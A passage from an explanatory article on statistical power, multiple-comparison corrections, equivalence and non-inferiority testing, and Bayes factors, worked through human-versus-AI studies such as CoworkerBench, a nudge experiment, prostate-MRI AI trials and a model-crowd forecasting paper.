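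However, Barres et al. had also run the same agent on the same 30 tasks with the original colleagues on another occasion, and it scored 16.7%, 12.2 points lower than in the other set of runs. The p-value for that difference is 0.075 with correction and about 0.025 without it, so an analyst who made only this comparison would have found a significant difference between two sets of runs of the same agent under the same conditions. Compared with the lower-scoring set, the score with the new colleagues was only about 2 points lower.

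The 95% intervals in the six comparisons extended 6.5 to 13.6 points either side of the estimate. Multiplying these half-widths by 1.4 gives minimum detectable differences of roughly 9 to 19 points, even before any correction. The paper reports no significant change and publishes the interval widths, which is good practice because readers can see how large a change it could have missed.

*CoworkerBench* also includes a human baseline, in which professionals did the agents' jobs on 27 of the tasks. They worked a total of 186 working days, 126 of them with an AI assistant. The average agent scored 26 points higher than the professionals on technical requirements and 21 points higher on most requirements that involved other people. On discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence, it scored 1 point higher, with an interval from −11 to 15.

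The minimum detectable difference for discretion was therefore about 18 points. If agents were truly 10 points better or worse than these professionals, the study would have detected it only about a third of the time. (The conditions also favoured the agents, because the people worked against a clock running at eight times normal speed.)

### Three people per task

Jung and Na (2026), in *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, asked whether AI judges rate a chatbot as people do. The 32 AI judges were one model playing 32 personas. Each judge talked to the chatbot on 15 tasks and scored it from 0 to 1. Most of the 43 human raters did two tasks, so each task had 3 to 10 human ratings.

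The human and AI averages differed significantly on six of the 15 tasks before correction and on two after it. Jung and Na report no significant difference on the other 13, but these comparisons were unlikely to detect one. If people's and judges' scores are equally spread, a task with 10 human ratings can reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.0 standard deviations, and a task with three can detect only those of at least about 1.7. Correcting for 15 comparisons raises these minimums to about 1.5 and 2.4, while Cohen's rough guideline for a large effect is 0.8.

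The largest standardised difference in the study was not significant. On a simple information task for software developers, three people gave the chatbot an average of 0.60 and the AI judges gave it 0.81. The gap was 1.49 standard deviations, with p = 0.068 before correction and 1.00 after. Jung and Na acknowledge that more balanced recruitment would strengthen their claims about individual tasks, and their main conclusion relies on an equivalence test across all 15 tasks.

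### Correcting for many comparisons

With a p-value cut-off of 0.05, a study that makes 15 independent comparisons has a 54% chance of at least one false alarm if there are no real differences. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every p-value by the number of comparisons. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by that number, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Holm's method gives the same protection against false alarms and misses fewer real differences.

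Either correction reduces power because each comparison has to pass a stricter test. The table shows the strictest threshold that Holm's method applies, which is also the Bonferroni threshold.

| Comparisons | Threshold for p | Minimum detectable difference | Shared items needed to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 2.8 standard errors | 750 |
| 15 | 0.0033 | 3.8 standard errors | 1,370 |
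| 190 | 0.00026 | 4.5 standard errors | 1,940 |
| 666 | 0.000075 | 4.8 standard errors | 2,210 |

The last row is the number of pairs among 37 models. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, compares 37 models with a sample of 100. Its minimum detectable difference is 0.28 standard deviations for a single comparison and 0.48 after Holm's correction for all the pairs.

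Statistical corrections can change which differences on a leaderboard are significant. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing language models, reanalysed a public comparison of several models. After correction, a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other were not significant.

In *CoworkerBench*, the best configuration passed 68.2% of tasks and the runner-up 57.3%. The uncorrected p-value for this difference is 0.004, but Holm's correction for all 190 pairs of the 20 configurations raises it to 0.319.

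Whether correcting for all 190 pairs is too strict depends on the question. If the researchers had chosen the leader before the study, they would have needed to correct only for its 19 comparisons with the others. Based on the published p-values, its lead over the runner-up would then be significant, at about 0.008. But the leader was identified by its score, which may have been highest partly through luck, so correcting for all 190 pairs is safer. A study avoids this problem if it compares one system with one human baseline, both chosen in advance.

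### Why weak studies exaggerate

Significant results from small studies tend to overstate the effect, so reaching significance despite a small sample does not make a result especially impressive. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) explains this problem to language researchers, drawing on a 2014 paper by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin.

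In one example, 65% of all people prefer system B to system A, and researchers ask a sample which one they prefer. The study has just over 80% power with 100 people and about 30% with 25. With 25 people, a result in B's favour is significant only if at least 18 of them (72%) choose B, so every significant finding for B in a study of that size overstates its popularity. Among significant results for B, the average share choosing B is 76% with 25 people and about 66% with 100.

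The exaggeration is much worse when power is lower. If the true gap between the person and the system who each attempted 50 separate items is 5 points, the study has about 8% power. A gap has to exceed 19 points to be significant, and the average significant gap would be about 23 points, nearly five times the true gap. About one significant result in twelve would have the wrong side ahead. Gelman and Carlin call the exaggeration a type M error, for magnitude, and the wrong direction a type S error, for sign.

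If journals and companies publish mainly significant results, readers will see the exaggerated gaps but not the many studies that found no significant difference. A surprisingly large human–AI gap in a small study is therefore a reason to repeat the study with more data before relying on the size of the gap.

Card and colleagues warned early on that many language benchmarks were too small to support the claims researchers based on them. They compared the improvements that papers had claimed on GLUE, then a popular collection of language tests, with the improvements each test could detect.

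| GLUE test | Items | Minimum detectable difference (points) | Average claimed improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

By one estimate, only 46% of the past comparisons examined had adequate power. The models in those comparisons are obsolete, but the same power calculations apply whenever leading systems have similar scores.

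Researchers should calculate power before they see the results, using the smallest difference that would matter. Card and colleagues warn, as does Jarmak, that calculating it afterwards from the observed gap is circular, because this "observed power" is just the p-value in another form. For example, a result with p = 0.05 always has an observed power of about 50%.

*JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much AI graders' verdicts change with the wording of the prompt, labels 36 of its 87 comparisons underpowered because their minimum detectable difference exceeds the observed difference. Under the 2.8 rule, this label means little more than that p is above 0.005. The paper still rightly advises against treating a small estimate from an underpowered comparison as evidence that the effect is small.

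### When twelve people are enough

Small samples are adequate when the gap is huge. Barton's *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (October 2026) reported a study by the company Mercor that compared 12 licensed accountants with AI models on four month-end accounting tasks. The accountants had to find the right numbers in a company's files, do the calculations and produce a table of results. Without AI, they averaged about 37%, with a range of 0% to about 90%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts.

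The article gives no standard error, but the range of scores shows that sampling luck among the accountants can't explain a gap of 63 points. Scores between 0% and 90% with an average of 37% are most spread out if every accountant scores either 0% or 90%. Even then, the standard error of the average for 12 people would be about 13 points, so the gap would be nearly five standard errors. Testing more accountants would give a better estimate of their average but would be very unlikely to change which side won.

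The small number of tasks is a bigger limitation. A model that failed half of such tasks would still have a one-in-sixteen chance of succeeding on all of four tasks chosen at random, and repeating those four would not reveal its failures on the others.

Mercor had also simplified the tasks from its *APEX-Accounting* benchmark. The best of nine models scored 56.4% on the full benchmark of 160 tasks in July 2026 (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026). Barton notes that the designers originally meant the tasks to stump AI models, so overlooking a single number could lead to a very low score. The tasks also left out much of an accountant's job, such as talking to clients and asking colleagues for help.

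Mercor, where *CoworkerBench*'s corresponding author also works, sells AI evaluation and training data, so it has a commercial interest in comparisons like this one. Barton does say that the results do not mean accountants are replaceable. The study is strong evidence that the model beats accountants like these on these four tasks, but weak evidence about accounting as a whole.

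## What a non-significant difference does and does not show

A study that is too small to detect a difference will usually report "no significant difference". That is accurate in the results section, but the summary often changes it to "performs like a human". The same claim also appears as "comparable", "matched" and, on the forecasting leaderboard ForecastBench, "statistically indistinguishable".

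*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes the same problem in a medical trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. With so few, the trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they cared about existed. Two identical treatments would also produce a significant result 5% of the time, by chance, so the trial could barely distinguish the two situations. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

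Altman and Bland also cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five found a significant effect, but together the trials showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Altman and Bland think doctors took a long time to appreciate the value of the main drug, streptokinase, because of the non-significant results.

### Three intervals that contain zero

Suppose three studies each compare people with agents and report no significant difference.

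| Study | People's lead (points) | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −2 to 3 | 0.70 |
| B | 1 | −15 to 17 | 0.90 |
| C | 7 | −1 to 15 | 0.09 |

Study A is good evidence that people and agents perform about equally, at least if a difference of 3 points is too small to matter. Study B is compatible with a large lead for either side, so we learn almost nothing from it. Its p-value is the highest, but this only means that the estimate happened to land close to zero. It isn't strong support for equality, though people sometimes read a high p-value that way.

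In Study C, people seem to be ahead, with a best estimate of 7 points. Describing all three studies as showing "human-level performance" would be roughly right for A, unsupported for B and probably wrong for C.

### When one system is "significantly worse" and another is not

Studies that test several AI systems often compare each one with people and then sort the systems into two groups, those that did significantly worse and those that "matched" human performance. Systems in the second group aren't necessarily better than those in the first, though readers naturally assume they are.

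In *The difference*, Gelman (2005) imagines two experiments with the same standard error of 10. One estimates an effect of 25, which is significant, and the other an effect of 10, which is not. The estimates differ by 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so chance could easily explain the difference. In *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*, Gelman and Stern (2006) stress that even large changes in significance can reflect small, non-significant differences in the underlying effects. This goes beyond the familiar complaint that p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 fall on opposite sides of an arbitrary line.

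The mistake is easy to make when two systems are compared with the same human baseline. Suppose people average 60%, system A 51% and system B 53%. The standard error is 2.4 points for the human average and 3.2 points for each system, so each human–AI gap has a standard error of √(2.4² + 3.2²) = 4 points.

| Comparison | Gap (points) | Standard error | Gap in standard errors | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
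| People and system A | 9 | 4.0 | 2.25 | 0.02 |
| People and system B | 7 | 4.0 | 1.75 | 0.08 |
| System B and system A | 2 | 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.66 |

A paper could report that A performed significantly worse than people while B reached human level, even though comparing A and B directly gives no real evidence that B is better. The human average cancels out of that comparison because both systems were compared with the same people. Claiming that two systems differ requires testing the difference between them.

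The same applies to claims that AI helps one group more than another. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* describes researchers who find that training has a significant effect in mutant mice but not in normal ones, and conclude that the effects differ. They should have tested whether one effect was larger than the other. If an AI assistant significantly improves the scores of novices but not of experts, researchers need to test whether the novices' improvement was larger than the experts' before concluding that novices benefit more.

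### "Human-like" in a study of nudges

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) contains both errors. Players in its game choose between baskets of prizes whose contents are mostly hidden, and can spend points to reveal more. The researchers compared eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o3-Mini, with people who had played the game in an earlier study.

One comparison was of how many cells of information people and the model uncovered before choosing. The statistic D is the largest gap between their two cumulative distributions. For example, D = 0.16 means that, at the number of cells where the gap is largest, the shares of games in which players uncovered that many cells or fewer differ by 16 percentage points.

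| Experiment and model | D | p | Description in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions, o3-Mini | 0.18 | 0.09 | "human-like behavior" |
| Suggestions, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.15 | 0.22 | "human-like behavior" |
| Highlighting, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.16 | 0.07 | "somewhat human-like behavior" |
| Defaults, three models | 0.16 to 0.34 | below 0.03 | "improved alignment" |

(In the suggestions and defaults rows, the models had extra help: a prompt to reason step by step, or examples of human games.)

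A distance (D) of 0.16 was significant in the defaults experiment, while a larger distance of 0.18 counted as "human-like" in the suggestions experiment, probably because the number of games differed. The published p-values are consistent with a comparison of about 107 games per side for suggestions, 150 for highlighting and 170 for defaults. At those sample sizes, and before any correction for multiple comparisons, D has to exceed about 0.19, 0.16 and 0.15 respectively to be significant. A model can therefore be labelled "human-like" just because the researchers ran fewer games.

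The second error appears in the comparison of players' points. In the suggestions experiment without a nudge, people averaged 171.0 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 163.4 (p = 0.06). The paper says that Gemini matched human performance and that models scoring up to 160.1 performed significantly worse. But the best of those models scored only about 3 points below Gemini, which scored 7.6 points below people.

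Choosing baskets at random earns 150 points, so Gemini's shortfall was more than a third of the gap between people and random play. It seems odd to call that a match. Cherep and colleagues' main conclusion, that nudges influence these models much more than they influence people, doesn't depend on this wording.

### Did ChatGPT help research teams?

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, of which 33 worked without AI, 35 used ChatGPT as an assistant and 35 had to let ChatGPT lead the work. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social-science paper, look for errors in its code or data and propose further checks. The events took place in 2024, using the versions of ChatGPT available at the time.

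Only 37% of the AI-led teams reproduced the results, compared with 94% of the human-only teams and 91% of the AI-assisted teams. The comparison between the last two groups is harder to interpret. The differences below are AI-assisted minus human-only, adjusted for factors such as team size and software.

| Outcome | Human-only average | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | −1.8 points | −14.4 to 10.7 |
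| Minor errors found | 1.00 | +0.31 | −0.46 to 1.08 |
| Major errors found | 1.70 | −1.02 | −1.74 to −0.30 |

The title is accurate, because the study did not find that AI-assisted teams outperformed human-only teams. But a reader could easily take it to mean that ChatGPT made no difference, which the results don't support for any of these outcomes.

Human-only teams were clearly better at finding major errors, with more than twice as many on average as AI-assisted teams. For minor errors, the data are consistent both with ChatGPT nearly halving the number that teams find and with ChatGPT doubling it. The minimum detectable difference was about 1.1 errors, which is more than the human-only teams found in total. Since 94% of human-only teams reproduced the results, AI assistance could have raised that rate by at most 6 percentage points, far too little for a study of this size to detect.

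The abstract calls the reproduction rates "comparable" and says that AI assistance "provided no measurable advantages". The second phrase is better if readers notice the word "measurable".

### AI models make the same mistakes

People increasingly ask AI models to summarise research, so it matters whether the models also confuse "not significant" with "no difference". McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, tested this with questions that academic researchers had often got wrong in earlier studies. In one question, they gave the average survival after diagnosis for two groups of cancer patients, 8.2 and 7.5 months, and asked for the most accurate summary of the result. They varied the p-value.

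One version of the question was explicitly limited to the patients in the study, which made the p-value irrelevant because 8.2 is larger than 7.5. Most models did reasonably well on that version. When the question didn't state this limit, several chose the right answer much more often at p = 0.049 than at p = 0.051. Claude 3 Sonnet answered that the groups were "no different" in 1,566 trials, about half of the total. Adding the American Statistical Association's principles on p-values to the prompt didn't help and may have made things worse.

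Those tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, so they are weak evidence about current ones. They show how an AI-written summary could turn a correctly reported non-significant result into a false claim of equality. Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025), an article about the study, gives McShane's example of how little the labels "significant" and "non-significant" mean. A first study with p = 0.005 and a replication with p = 0.19 are entirely compatible. If the two studies are the same size and point the same way, their estimates differ by only about one standard error of the difference.

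### How an equivalence test works

In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that there is a difference large enough to matter, rather than no difference. Researchers can claim equivalence only if the data contradict that hypothesis. A small, noisy study will therefore usually fail an equivalence test, even though it can easily produce a non-significant difference.

The researchers first need an equivalence margin, the largest difference that they would still count as too small to matter. The standard method is called two one-sided tests, or TOST, and drug regulators use it to check that a generic medicine delivers about the same dose as the original. For a human–AI comparison, it works as follows:

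1. Choose the margin M before seeing the data.
2. Estimate the gap d and its standard error SE, using the right unit of analysis.
3. Test whether the true gap is above −M, by calculating t₁ = (d + M) / SE.
4. Test whether the true gap is below M, by calculating t₂ = (M − d) / SE.
5. Conclude that the two sides are equivalent only if both t₁ and t₂ exceed 1.645, which corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.05 in a large sample. Small samples need a higher threshold.

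This gives the same answer as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −M and M. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error rate on its own side. The tests need no multiple-comparison correction because both have to pass.

Suppose the margin is 5 points and two studies both find that people lead by 1 point. The standard error is 2 points in one study and 4 points in the other.

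| | Standard error 2 | Standard error 4 |
|---|---|---|
| t₁ = (1 + 5) / SE | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| t₂ = (5 − 1) / SE | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Larger of the two one-sided p-values | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 90% interval (points) | −2.3 to 4.3 | −5.6 to 7.6 |
| Equivalent within 5 points? | Yes | Not shown |
| p-value in an ordinary test | 0.62 | 0.80 |

Neither study finds a significant difference, but only the more precise one shows equivalence. The other shows neither a difference nor equivalence, so its result is inconclusive and it needs more data.

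A difference can also be statistically significant even when the two groups are equivalent. If people led by 1 point with a standard error of 0.4, the lead would be statistically significant (p = 0.01) but well inside the equivalence margin.

For Brodeur and colleagues' reproduction rates, a margin of 10 points gives t₂ = (10 + 1.8) / 6.3 = 1.87, which passes, but t₁ = (−1.8 + 10) / 6.3 = 1.30, which fails. The study therefore can't rule out that ChatGPT lowered the rate by more than 10 points. Researchers have to choose the margin in advance, because anyone who had seen the 90% interval, which runs from about −12 to 9, could pick a margin of 13 and declare the teams equivalent.

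Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. For an 80% chance of passing when the true gap is exactly zero, the margin has to be about 2.9 standard errors. If people and a system attempt the same pass/fail items, with pass rates of about 60% and a correlation of 0.5, a 5-point margin requires about 820 items. If the true gap is 2 points, it requires about 1,650. (Researchers who compared language models with a human crowd ran an equivalence test on 31 forecasting questions, although forecasts have graded scores and the arithmetic is different.)

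Passing the test also shows less if the task was too easy. In the ChatGPT study, all 33 human-only teams and all 35 AI-assisted teams proposed at least one good check on the paper's findings, so that measure could not show whether either group was better. Equivalence on one set of tasks doesn't guarantee equivalence on another. In *Terminal Agents*, Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared agents that work by typing commands into a computer and found that their relative performance depended on the benchmark.

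### Non-inferiority and the prostate scans

Sometimes only one direction matters. A hospital that is considering an AI system for reading scans wants to know that it isn't meaningfully worse than radiologists, and would be delighted if it were better. A non-inferiority test covers this case by keeping only one of the two one-sided tests. If d is the AI's score minus the human score, the AI passes when the lower end of the 95% interval for d is above −M. (Using a 95% interval instead of a 90% one makes this stricter than a single test from TOST.)

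Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2024) used this design in *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)*. They trained an AI system on 9,207 prostate scans and compared it with 62 radiologists from 20 countries on 400 other scans. Tissue samples and at least three years of follow-up established which patients had clinically significant cancer. The researchers set a margin of 0.05 in their analysis plan. They had also published a study protocol, *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists at Prostate Cancer Detection in MRI* (2022), before the results.

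The main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a reader gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen scan with significant cancer than to one without. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AI scored 0.91 and the radiologists averaged 0.86. The lower end of the 95% interval for the difference was 0.02. This is above the non-inferiority margin of −0.05, so the AI was non-inferior, and above zero, so it was also superior.

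Saha explains in *PI-CAI Study Evaluates AI for Detecting Prostate Cancer on MRI* that the team planned to test for superiority only if the AI passed the non-inferiority test. Fixing this order in advance lets researchers run both tests without raising the overall risk of a statistical false positive.

The study also compared the AI with the original readings of 1,000 scans in routine practice, where radiologists knew the patient's history and could consult colleagues. When both detected 96.1% of significant cancers, the AI correctly cleared 68.9% of the other patients and the radiologists cleared 69.0%. The lower end of the interval for that difference was −0.04.

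The paper's abstract says that non-inferiority "was not confirmed" in this comparison because the AI's figure was lower, and The ASCO Post's *Prostate Cancer Detection With AI vs Radiologist Readings of MRI* repeated that conclusion. But a non-inferiority test is designed to allow a slightly lower score, and the abstract also says that −0.04 is above the margin of −0.05, so by that criterion the AI passed. Because the abstract contradicts itself, the interval is a better guide to the result than the words "was not confirmed".

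Both comparisons used existing scans. According to EMJ's *AI vs Radiologists in Prostate MRI Cancer Detection*, the PARADIGM trial aims to recruit 500 men and test whether AI is non-inferior to radiologists on the same patients as they come in.

### The Bayesian alternative

None of these tests gives the probability that people and agents are about equal, which is probably what most readers want to know. A Bayesian analysis can give it, but it requires a prior, a statement of how plausible different gaps were before the study.

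The simplest approach is to combine the prior with the data and calculate the probability that the true gap is inside the margin. If all gaps were equally plausible beforehand, then in the two studies where people led by 1 point, the probability that the true gap is within 5 points is 98% with a standard error of 2 and 77% with a standard error of 4. In the invented study of 20 people and 4 agents, where people led by 8 points, it is only about 30%. These probabilities distinguish between three studies that would all be reported as "not significant".

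Another approach is the Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than another:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is no difference / probability of the data if there is a difference

To calculate a Bayes factor, researchers have to specify a prior, which describes the sizes of difference they would expect if there is one. Suppose that for the 20 people and 4 agents, the expected gaps follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. The Bayes factor is then about 1, so the data support neither hypothesis over the other. If the standard deviation is 30 points, the Bayes factor is about 2 in favour of no difference, because the observed gap is only 8 points and much larger gaps would be likely under this prior. This dependence on the prior is the main objection to Bayes factors, so researchers should report the result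 for several reasonable priors.

Bayes factors have the advantage of separating inconclusive results from evidence of no effect. *An attempt to replicate action-effect learning and its generalization without stimulus-stimulus learning*, a psychology paper, required a Bayes factor of at least 6 in either direction and simulated how often its experiments would reach that. With 30 participants and a true effect of 0.4 standard deviations, 38% of simulated experiments found evidence for the effect, fewer than 1% found evidence against it and 62% were ambiguous. With 57 participants, the ambiguous share fell to 33%. Most of those ambiguous results would have been non-significant in an ordinary test, and readers could have mistaken them for evidence of no effect.

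### Isn't any margin arbitrary?

A serious objection to equivalence and non-inferiority tests is that their conclusions depend on a margin that someone made up. In *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, an AI system scored 0.91 on 252 patients and the radiologists scored 0.95. The paper treated a 10% difference in performance as acceptable, so it concluded that the AI was non-inferior. But the AI had a 9% chance of ranking a pair of patients wrongly, nearly twice the radiologists' 5%.

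With PI-CAI's margin of 0.05, the AI would almost certainly have failed the non-inferiority test. A rough calculation from the published scores and number of patients gives a standard error of about 0.02 for the difference, so the confidence interval would extend to about −0.08, below the limit of −0.05.

A researcher who avoids choosing a margin and reads "not significant" as "equal" is still using one, which is whatever difference the study was too small to detect. That margin widens as the study's power falls. Readers can at least criticize an explicit margin, and there are two good ways to justify one.

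One way to choose a non-inferiority margin is to calculate it from costs. Suppose an agent costs $2 less per task than a person, and each failed task costs $40 to put right. The agent breaks even if it fails on 5 more tasks in every 100 than the person, so a buyer who only cares about money could use a margin of 5 points. If each failure costs $400, the margin shrinks to half a point, and a non-inferiority test would need roughly 75,000 shared items. It would then be better to admit that no feasible test can show the agent is good enough.

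The other way to set the margin is to base it on a well-understood gap between two groups. If senior accountants outscore newly qualified ones by 6 points on a test, a margin of 10 points would allow a system that is worse than a newly qualified accountant to count as equal to a senior one. A margin of 3 points, half the gap, would be much easier to defend. Drug researchers use similar reasoning when they set the margin at a fraction of the standard drug's advantage over a placebo, so that a useless drug is unlikely to pass.

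In the nudging game, people beat random play by 21 points. A generous standard would count Gemini 1.5 Pro as having "matched" people if it fell short of them by less than half that gap, or 10.5 points. The 90% interval for its shortfall extends to about 14 points, so the result does not justify that claim even by this standard.

The margin also has to apply to a measure that reflects what matters. *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* compared AI software with radiologists on 959 patients and called their overall performance comparable, with AUROCs of 0.763 and 0.739 (p = 0.28). But at the usual threshold for suspicion, the radiologists detected 96.0% of the 830 patients with significant cancer and missed about 33, while the AI detected 91.3% and missed about 72. The AI also raised fewer false alarms, so which performed better depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to order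 an unnecessary biopsy.

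## A worked case: twelve language models and a human crowd

*Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a group of language models could forecast world events as well as a crowd of people. Its abstract calls the two crowds "statistically indistinguishable". The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are long superseded, and the argument about AI forecasting now concerns superforecasters, people with exceptional track records. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute claimed in July 2026 that AI had reached parity with them. The study is still a good statistical case because it reports enough numbers for readers to check most of its results.

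Figures described below as recalculated come from the paper's published averages, standard deviations and test statistics, and from its list of both crowds' scores on each question. They do not appear in the paper.

### How the study worked

The 31 yes/no questions came from a public tournament that ran on the forecasting site Metaculus from October 2023 to January 2024. One was whether Bitcoin would reach $40,000 before the end of the year. The researchers put each question to 12 models within 48 hours of its opening and asked each model three times. The model crowd's forecast was the median, or middle value, of the models' answers.

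The human crowd's forecast was the median that Metaculus displayed at about the same time. The paper's figure of 925 forecasters counts everyone who made at least one forecast during the tournament, so the crowd for any one question was probably much smaller. The researchers also collected the crowd's forecasts early. The first version of the paper, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), notes that the human forecasts in a second experiment were more accurate because they were collected later.

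The study measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives 70% to an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Lower is better, and a forecaster with no knowledge can score 0.25 by always saying 50%.

The study was careful in several ways. The models forecast events that hadn't happened yet, so the answers couldn't have been in their training data. The researchers registered their main tests in advance and labelled the analyses they added later.

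The first registered test compared the model crowd with always saying 50%, which scores 0.25. The model crowd averaged 0.20, which was significantly better (p = 0.026). The human crowd averaged 0.19, but the paper doesn't report the same test for it. A recalculation gives p of about 0.09, because the human crowd's scores varied more from question to question. So only the models did significantly better than always saying 50%, even though the people had the better average. This doesn't show that the models were better forecasters, and it illustrates Gelman and Stern's warning about comparing significance levels.

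### A gap of 0.01 and an interval of 0.16

The second registered test compared the two crowds directly.

| | Model crowd | Human crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Standard deviation across questions | 0.12 | 0.19 |

The difference was not significant (t = 0.19, p = 0.850). The paper doesn't give a confidence interval, but one can be calculated from the standard error of the difference, which is roughly √((0.12² + 0.19²)/31) = 0.040, or 0.041 using the paper's more precise test statistics. The gap was 0.008 before rounding, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.07 to +0.09, where positive numbers mean that the model crowd was less accurate.

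The range is very wide for Brier scores. At one end, the model crowd would be far better than the human crowd, with a score of about 0.12 against 0.19. At the other, it would score about 0.28, which is worse than always saying 50%. (The first test makes that end implausible, but the comparison between the crowds doesn't rule it out by itself.)

The minimum detectable difference is 2.8 × 0.041, or about 0.115. The human crowd's advantage over always saying 50% was only 0.06. If the model crowd had really been 0.06 worse than the human crowd, this test would have detected the difference about three times in ten.

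On the 31 questions studied, the human crowd was slightly more accurate than the model crowd, so Schoenegger and colleagues aren't quite right to conclude from the result that the model crowd is "neither more nor less accurate than the human crowd" on those questions. That comparison doesn't require a significance test. The test is for inferring how the crowds would compare on other questions like these, and we can conclude almost nothing about that from the result.

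### What pairing could have changed

The test has 60 degrees of freedom, the number for two separate groups of 31 scores (31 + 31 − 2), as if the crowds had answered different questions. But both crowds answered the same 31 questions, so a paired test, with 30 degrees of freedom, would have been the natural choice.

If the two crowds' scores had a correlation of 0.5, a paired test would have reduced the standard error from 0.041 to about 0.030 and the minimum detectable difference from 0.115 to about 0.085. If the correlation was negative, a paired test would have given a larger standard error than the published unpaired test, which would then have overstated the study's precision.

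Pairing makes almost no difference. Recalculated from the scores on each question, the correlation is about 0.03 and the paired standard error is 0.040. The published analysis should in principle have used a paired test, but its result is practically correct.

The lack of correlation means that the two crowds reached similar averages in different ways. The model crowd's forecasts were cautious. On 18 of the 31 questions it scored either 0.12, the score for putting about 65% on the correct outcome, or 0.36, the score for putting 60% on the wrong one. The human crowd took more risks. It was more accurate than the model crowd on 19 questions, less accurate on 11 and tied on one, but it missed by 88 percentage points on whether the US Supreme Court would decide by the end of 2023 about hearing a case on presidential immunity, and by 80 points on whether a major shipping company would announce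 a return to the Red Sea.

Without those two questions, the human crowd would have led by 0.05 instead of 0.01. That lead would still not be significant (p of about 0.10), and dropping the questions on which one side did worst would unfairly favor that side. But because two of the 31 questions can change the gap this much, the gap is not a reliable guide to how the crowds would compare on another 31.

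A second experiment in the same paper shows how much statistical power pairing can add. The researchers showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human crowd's forecast and let them revise their own. They compared each revised forecast with a plain average of the model's first forecast and the human one. The average scored better by only 0.01 for GPT-4 and 0.02 for Claude 2, but both differences were significant in a paired test. The two forecasts drew on mostly the same information, so their scores rose and fell together and most of the noise cancelled out.

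Those paired tests have a different weakness, which is that they count repeated runs of a question as new questions. They have 92 degrees of freedom, which means 93 pairs, or 31 questions with three runs each. In the worst case, where all three runs on a question gave identical results, the t statistics would shrink by a factor of √3, and p would rise from 0.011 to about 0.15 for GPT-4 and from 0.001 to about 0.05 for Claude 2. The correct p-values presumably lie between the reported and worst-case figures.

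The paper's evidence that the models leaned towards "yes" has the same problem, and probably an arithmetical error too. The 1,007 individual forecasts averaged 57.35%, which the paper reports as significantly above 50% (t = 86.2). The published average and standard deviation give t = 11.1. Testing the average against 0.5 instead of 50 gives 86.2, so the researchers seem to have entered 50% as 0.5. Even t = 11.1 is correct only if all 1,007 forecasts were independent. If all the forecasts on a question had moved together, t would be only about 2. The models may well have had this bias, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the reported t suggests.

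### A margin wide enough for someone who knows nothing

Schoenegger and colleagues added an equivalence test, which they had not registered in advance, because a non-significant difference doesn't show equality. They set the margin at half a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.5), or 0.081 in Brier score. Both one-sided tests were significant (p = 0.017 and p = 0.040), and they concluded that the model crowd was as accurate as the human crowd "within these bounds".

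The margin of 0.081 is too wide. A forecaster who knows nothing about the world and always says 50% scores 0.25. That is 0.06 worse than the human crowd, so by this definition the two are equivalent.

FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* made this point in September 2024. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and declares a conflict of interest, since cheap, excellent forecasts from simple prompts would make much of its work obsolete, but the arithmetic is easy to check. The article gives two more examples. Someone who knew every answer in advance, and scored 0, would count as equivalent to someone who gave 72% to everything that happened and 28% to everything that didn't. In one set of tournaments, the combined forecasts of superforecasters scored 0.146 and those of all participants scored 0.195. The gap of 0.049 is within the margin, so these would also count as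 equivalent, even though superforecasters are famous for their advantage.

A crowd can do better than always saying 50% and also be within 0.081 of the human crowd, so FutureSearch goes too far when it calls this definition of equivalence incompatible with the finding that the model crowd beat always saying 50%. The main problem is that the equivalence test adds very little to that finding.

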